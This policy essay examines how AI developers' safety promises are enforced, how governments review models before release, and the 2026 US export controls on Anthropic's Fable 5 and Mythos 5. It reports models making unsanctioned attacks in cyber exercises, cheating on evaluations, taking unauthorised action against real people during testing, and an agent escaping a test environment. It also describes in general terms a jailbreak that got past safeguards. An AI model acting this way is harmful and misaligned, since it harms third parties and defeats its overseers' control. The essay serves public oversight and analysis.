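| Deadline | The company sends the results to a named reviewer at least 14 days before release | The reviewer can confirm the date |
| Published evidence | On release day the company publishes the method, the scores and the name of the executive who approved the release | Whether the report is there and complete; the reviewer can say whether anything withheld matters |
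| Consequence | A model that fails stays unreleased until a classifier blocks biological weapons requests; if the company misses any step, it withdraws the model within 72 hours and says why | Whether people can still use the model, and whether it answers such requests |

Suppose the graduates with a search engine score 30% on average and those with the model score 42%. The difference is 12 points, well below the threshold. But with only 30 people in each group, chance could account for part of it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, the margin of error is:

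1.645 × 24 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 10 points

The interval therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points. Its upper end is above 20, so the model fails and needs the classifier. With 120 graduates in each group, the margin falls to about 5 points, the interval runs from 7 to 17, and the model passes. This rule is one way to deal with the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. The company has to act when the evidence is unclear, so it has a reason to pay for a better test.

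Some weaknesses remain. A written plan is weaker evidence than laboratory work, though it takes much less time to collect. A company can also get a low score by testing carelessly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The published method should list these techniques so the reviewer can check whether the testers used them.

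One of Anthropic's goals comes close to this standard. In February 2026, the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons requests. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, as measured by a report comparing what the two had found. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with reward programmes that ran from April to September. An outsider can check the date, the measure and the original wording, which the company left online. The main gap is that Anthropic judged the result itself.

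### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

California's attorney general is already using consumer protection law against OpenAI's safety assurances. Specific promises are easier to enforce this way because a court can check "we test every model" against the company's records, whereas "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs are thus using the companies' warnings of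 danger against them, as well as their assurances of safety. The case is difficult because private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must generally show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general need not do, and because a judge may hesitate to halt an industry under a general business statute. If the suit succeeded, it could discourage executives from speaking about risks.

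Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue under securities law over materially false statements in its offering documents. This gives the company a strong reason to keep its account of its safety policy up to date. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its automated research threshold, then said in its 10 November amendment that it had met it. The law requires that account to be accurate but does not oblige Anthropic to keep the policy, so a company that openly drops a promise and tells its investors faces much less legal risk than one that quietly breaks it.

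A contract can bind a company to the promise itself. A customer can write a safeguard into a purchase agreement, then leave or claim damages if the developer removes it. Reviewers can also negotiate rights. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract, and the public may never see it. Companies also make promises directly to governments, as Anthropic did in June 2026 during the dispute over export controls on two of its models.

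After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more hearings, document requests and subpoenas. It advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company can follow that advice by keeping better track of its promises, or by making fewer and vaguer ones. The second option is easier, which is a good argument for laws that specify what a framework must contain.

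### Flexibility and the temptation to weaken

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes corrected mistakes. The first version required a full round of tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods. It also required a safety margin to cover models trained with up to six times more computing, but nobody knew how to measure that margin with confidence. Both mistakes would have remained if the framework could not be changed.

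The same history shows that precise rules make breaches easier to identify. Because the testing interval was exactly three months, Anthropic could establish that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it published the lapse. It then lengthened the interval to six months, which may well have improved the tests but also made another breach less likely.

Companies can also weaken a promise by changing what it covers. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its automated research threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. It reasoned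 that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. Four months later it declared the threshold met despite the narrower definition.

Outsiders can often learn more from the timing of a change than from the company's explanation. If a company changes a threshold a year before any model comes near it, the change is probably a correction, but a change made while a model is failing the test deserves suspicion. Companies could avoid much of that suspicion by keeping the rules for each model unchanged once its training begins. In the biological weapons example, the company could still improve the test or raise the 20-point threshold, but only for the next model, and it would have to give 30 days' public notice first and keep the old wording online.

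## Reviewing a model before release

When a developer tests its own model, it chooses the tests and judges the results. In a pre-release review, a government body runs its own tests while the developer can still change the model, delay its release or limit who can use it. The United States and Britain review models only with the developer's consent. China requires companies to file with a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public.

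### The steps of a review

A review starts with an agreement on which versions of the model the testers get, how long they have access and what they may disclose. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, promises developers rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These rules also protect the public because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal systems that hold many sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

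The testers then choose what to measure, which can include what a model is able to do, such as breaking into a network, and what it does without being told to. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used simulated cybersecurity exercises to test whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Other AI models simulated the environment, so no real computer was at risk. Hard tests can take months to build, so officials often have to start building them before they know which model they will test.

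Ideally, the testers then run several versions of the same model. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do. A version with its classifiers off but its safety training intact shows whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests. The version with every safeguard on shows what an ordinary user could get. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers who see only the public version can miss what a thief with the weights could do, and testers who see only the version without safeguards can't tell how risky the public release would be.

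The testers report to the developer while there is still time to fix problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from a private evaluator of biological risks. SecureBio found that an early version of the model with its classifiers off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the fix mainly protects against someone who gets past the classifiers.

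UK AISI tested the same model during those weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions that it may launch |
| 10–13 November | UK AISI tests the model's hacking ability |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
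| 1–2 December | UK AISI and SecureBio publish their results |

The last step is the decision on release. The developer can go ahead, delay, add safeguards or give different users different versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public but reserved a version with fewer refusals for approved security specialists, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The developer makes this decision in Britain and, on paper, in the United States.

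### The two American channels

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Later that year, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, UK AISI reported at the time. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

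By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The number doesn't show how often a test led a developer to change a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Executive Order 14409 created a second channel on 2 June. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. The NSA uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to identify covered frontier models. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order sets no minimum period, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.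 The government has more time before public release if the partners get the model a few weeks before the public does.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. These include the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue based on the clause alone.

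The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. They reportedly finished it early that month but have not published it. Axios reported that the government reviews models under the framework on security terms agreed with the developer. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. UK AISI's test in November suggests that they may share them with at least one ally, though OpenAI may have needed American consent first.

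### The GPT-5.6 release

The first major test of the new policy came before the framework existed. In late June 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. After OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

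OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, saying it expected a general release in the coming weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch. Around 20 organisations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, a TechSpot article citing The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, without making clear what criteria it would use. The staggered launch was meant to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the models.

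On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The government published no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet and no account of what it learned during the preview. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials found a problem and saw OpenAI fix it, found no problem, or had no further reason to delay the launch.

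### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the voluntary scheme is in effect a licensing system, partly because of the threat of further export controls. It says no single step amounts to licensing, but the steps together do, because the government sets the standard, helps choose the first users and decides when the public gets the model.

The administration maintains that developers decide whether to release their models. The order disclaims any licensing power, and officials have described later dealings with developers as voluntary. When OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August because of the model's possible hacking ability, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's own safety framework required the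 slowdown, so this case is poor evidence of government control.

OpenAI has also called its participation voluntary. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI's position in June with that of Anthropic, which had disputed the export controls but had to take its models offline. Yet OpenAI said it did not want government previews to become a lasting requirement, according to the Free Press Journal. In September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, and he called the process productive. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was voluntary, "But we of course did it". A person familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

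The critics have the better case on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch but held the model back at the government's request, gave access to customers the government had approved, and launched broadly once officials had reportedly cleared it. The evidence for a general system is weaker. Settling that question would take a case in which a developer refused a request, released its model anyway and then faced retaliation, and no such case is publicly known.

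The word "licensing" may also make the current arrangement sound fairer than it is. Someone who applies for an ordinary licence usually knows the criteria, gets a written decision and can appeal against a refusal. A developer that receives an informal request from the White House has none of these protections. The Center for American Progress mainly objects that one president can use the government's power over releases in secret, without Congress or the courts. It does not oppose all such power, and even accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate.

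### The British test of the Astra models

UK AISI published a much fuller account of its tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested them on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into on its own. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In an earlier range, the testers had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Zero Energy has no planted route and had been through a security design review.

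| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline's five hours is the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

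Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above roughly 78%, but they do not show that it always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

The network differed from a real target in several ways. It had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but less to search. The testers also mistakenly gave the models more internal access than intended, although no login details. UK AISI says the models in effect started with a foothold in the network. In the next version, it plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

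These limits weaken any claim that the Astra models could break into a well-defended company from outside. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same range only a few months after its release. UK AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and that the Astra models can probably do more than this test showed.

All three models ran without their cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results therefore do not show how the public versions perform. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The institute finished testing that model four days before its release, but the results became public two weeks after the release.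 By then, GPT-6 Astra had been public for at least two months.

### China's mandatory filing

In China, most public chatbots in practice need the regulator's acceptance before launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The authorities call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because they can withhold acceptance.

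The company does most of the testing. It submits the results to the provincial branch of the regulator, along with information about its training data and content filters. The branch can also test the service before the national office completes the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk. When the model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

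The standard mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users, including political content, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A service could pass even if 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 were unacceptable. That tolerance may suit a test for offensive remarks, but it would make little sense for hacking, where one successful attack can do great damage.

| | United States | Britain | China |
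|---|---|---|---|
| Is review compulsory? | Not on paper | No | Yes, for most public chatbots |
| Main concern | National security, especially hacking | Dangerous abilities and unprompted harmful behaviour | Content of answers |
| Who runs the tests? | Government | Government | Company, with checks by the regulator |
| Who decides on release? | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Developer | Regulator, in effect |
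| What does the public learn? | Little about the process or results | Methods and results for some models | Which services have completed the filing |

China publishes its rules, pass marks and lists of accepted services, which makes its process more predictable than the unpublished American framework. However, the Chinese process gives less protection against dangerous abilities, and the Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering a service to the public in mainland China. Foreign governments have no part in the filing. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The two bodies needed no access agreement because anyone can download the model, but they could not ask for changes before its release.

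### How reviews go wrong

A review can fail simply because testers run out of time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, so four days would have allowed only two such runs in a row. Testers can run many copies at once, but they still need time to read the records and repeat tests that went wrong. UK AISI has also found that limiting an AI agent's computing budget changes the ability that a test measures, so a rushed review can make a model look safer than it is. The developer may also still be changing the model during the review. SecureBio received the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra eleven days into its review, which left a week to test them before its final report. An agreement could require the developer to give testers the version meant for release a set number of days before launch, and to restart that period after any later change to the model's safeguards.

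Reviewers can also misread test results. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut may score highly without the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers need full records of what the model did. They can get these records when they run the model themselves, but a developer may be less willing to share its training data or internal test results. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the federal scheme could face more probing questions on such matters. Companies can decline to answer because the scheme is voluntary.

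Testing can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation by UK AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later tightened the security of its testing systems. A government should be able to show that it can contain a model before asking for a version with the safeguards off.

The American review is also too secretive. The NSA has a good reason to classify its benchmark, but publishing how long a review can last, who makes the decision and how a developer can object would give an attacker no useful information.

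Without such rules, it is hard to exclude favouritism. Early access to a frontier model lets a hospital or bank find and fix weaknesses in its systems before attackers can use the same model. It also gives a company a head start on its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart, or that holds back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested release its own. It has no evidence that either has happened. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners in advance, and the list of partners once the model is public, would make such abuses much easier to detect.

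Even a fair and thorough review can come too late if it is timed to a model's release, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's servers escaped from a test environment, so checks before public release would not necessarily have prevented the attack. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it did and an alignment test it had to pass before staff could use it. These checks come at the right time, but OpenAI designed and ran them itself. The federal order already lets developers ask whether a model still under development qualifies for review. The government could use that early contact to agree on testing before staff start using the model widely, when a dangerous result could still change how they use it.

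## Restricting a released model: the 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Government testers examined Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued an order that took the model offline worldwide, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past those safeguards. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the controls after 18 days but kept the right to bring them back.

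### From release to restoration

Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, but a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, could in principle have given them to anyone.

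Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

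Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which it published that day. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed online. The next day a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

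More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate security work, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models also weakened allied governments' cyber capabilities.

After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented. On 26 June he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* broke the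 news on the day OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6.

Commerce thus cleared the model with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models. Officials could name every organisation that would get Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public and its safety depended on its safeguards. During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report.

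On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners.

### What the two sides disputed

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic showed officials a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. On this account, the government imposed export controls reluctantly and as a last resort.

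Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results were trivial. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new one, since nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

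Those tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing attackers didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. A jailbreak demonstrated on easy problems, which weak and strong models can both solve, might still work on hard problems that only the strong model can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

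Anthropic's account also became less favourable to the company as it gave more detail. On 12 June, it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, after the two sides had reached an agreement.

They also differ on what happened before the order. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. The company says that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not specify the national security concern. Both accounts could be true if officials asked by telephone and gave few details, and Anthropic declined because it thought the finding harmless. A written request with the evidence and a deadline for a reply would have left a record of which side was being unreasonable. It might also have made the order unnecessary, since Anthropic built a classifier against the technique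 in less than three weeks.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the company was still fighting the designation in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on other models with comparable hacking ability. But Commerce lifted the controls quickly once Anthropic had made changes, and within two weeks of the order the White House had asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, to hold back GPT-5.6. Both facts are evidence against a campaign aimed only at Anthropic.

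### What Anthropic undertook

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the US government. It said that they combined its existing work with new proposals.

- **Early access.** Before the broad release of any model that "materially" advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated agencies the model and its safeguards to test. Its technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
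- **Information sharing.** It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and give them the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can test them. It will send them its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under Executive Order 14409.
- **Joint research.** It will create teams to work on priorities shared with the government, and provide computing power for government testing and research.
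- **Common standards.** It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools that officials can use across the industry.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Few of these promises would be easy to enforce as written. Anthropic does not say how many days of early access it will give or how much computing power it will provide, and the company would presumably judge whether a new model "materially" advances the frontier. An outsider could check whether Anthropic has joined the clearinghouse. The government could check whether it received a threat report before the public did, because both dates would be on record.

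Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, has its own list of conditions. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work out protocols with officials for its present and later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity. The last commitment is broader than Anthropic's published version. A criminal's failed attempt to write a phishing email with Fable 5 would be malicious activity, but hardly part of a "significant" pattern of misuse. Unless Anthropic and the government agree on a threshold for reports, the company could keep its public promise and still break the one in the letter.

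The consequences of a breach are clearer. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments or if circumstances change. The voluntary commitments therefore carry a penalty, unlike most such promises. But a change in circumstances is such a broad ground that the department would not need to prove a breach. On 26 June, Lutnick had reserved a similar right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

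Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, when he announced the withdrawal. Diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. This wording gives a reason for the officials' change of position but doesn't specify a test result or safeguard for other developers to aim for.

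### The legal argument

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice or a comment period.

BIS had used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. They were often a first step towards public rules. The June letter was much broader because it covered nearly all foreigners everywhere and a product that had been under no export restriction.

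#### The regulation cited

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the order's scope does not match its legal basis. Commerce cited 15 CFR 744.22, which targets military intelligence in a limited list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order covered people from every foreign country unless they were lawful residents of the United States, so a hospital in Canada needed a licence just as a Chinese intelligence agency did. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

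The department could argue that a ban limited to a few countries would not work because a foreign agent can easily pose as a Canadian. That is a fair practical point about online services, but it would apply to almost anything sold over the internet, and the regulation's list of countries would then mean very little.

#### Interim controls

Commerce also cited a provision of the 2018 Act, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. This provision fits a new AI model better than a rule about military intelligence does. It also raises a procedural question, because another part of the same section provides for interagency review and public notice when the government identifies a technology to control. The head of BIS later testified that no interagency review was needed. If so, Commerce can restrict a model without needing the NSA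 or any other agency to agree that the danger is real.

#### Exports and releases

Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce could legally stop only exports. The letter covered both sending the models out of the country and "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country.

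Neither describes a chatbot well. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

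| Who gets access | What that person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic, without US permanent residence, who works with the weights | The technology itself | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A French student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to correct an essay | An answer | Doubtful, because the student learns nothing about how the model works |
| A company in Berlin that uses Fable 5 over the internet | An answer, sent abroad | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |
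| A foreign user who obtains working attack code | Information that could help someone build or use a controlled cyber tool | Arguably, for that answer |

The law was therefore clearest in how it applied to Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover them. The bill does not prove this, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

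#### Distillation and dangerous answers

Commerce has two ways to argue that hosted access is an export after all.

The first is distillation. If a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers, giving it access might amount to handing over the technology. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code that programmers write from the object code that a computer runs. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of extraction does not by itself make something a release.

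The analogy helps Anthropic but is not conclusive. Companies already distil rival models on a large scale, so the risk is real. But a distilled model imitates the original's behaviour without containing its weights, and a student who asks for help with one essay is not distilling anything. Distillation is a much stronger argument for limiting accounts that send millions of queries than for banning all foreigners.

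The second argument is that the models' answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build such a tool could qualify. The model plainly releases that answer to the user. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible enough to be arguable. But Commerce put the licence requirement on the two models rather than on any category of answer, and most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify a total ban on this basis, the department would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak.

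#### The exception for published software

Section 734.7 exempts published software from the regulations. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public, so the exemption gives the company what Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out".

This defence is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because if users receive only answers and never the model, it is not clear that Anthropic published the model either. A lawyer would present the two as alternatives. If access does not release the model, there was no export, and if it does, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the whole world. The second alternative would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

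#### Other powers

Commerce had few better options. A rule from the Biden administration had put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers to restrict cloud services, as it has done against Russia. But Congress has barred it from restricting "informational materials" under the main sanctions statute, and a model's answers may well qualify. An older executive order on foreign threats to communications technology covers imports rather than exports.

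Scholars differ on the strength of the government's case. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, found the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay, written afterwards, calls the directive's backing novel and uncertain. The second view is more persuasive given the published text. Commerce could probably restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, but it had a weak basis for cutting off ordinary foreign users, who were nearly everyone the order was meant to reach.

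### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), would serve well as a checklist for any official who plans to restrict a model:

- Which laws does the department rely on, and did it follow the procedures in them?
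- What technical tests support the finding, and who carried them out?
- Do other available models, including open-weight ones, have the same ability, and did the department test them against the same standard?
- When did officials first raise their concern, and did the developer see the evidence and get a chance to fix the problem?
- What must the developer do to have the restriction lifted, who decides, and how long will it take?

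The members asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected partners. He partly answered the last question in a letter four days later, which named the commitments on which he based the withdrawal. But developers still have little basis for predicting what would lead to a ban or end one.

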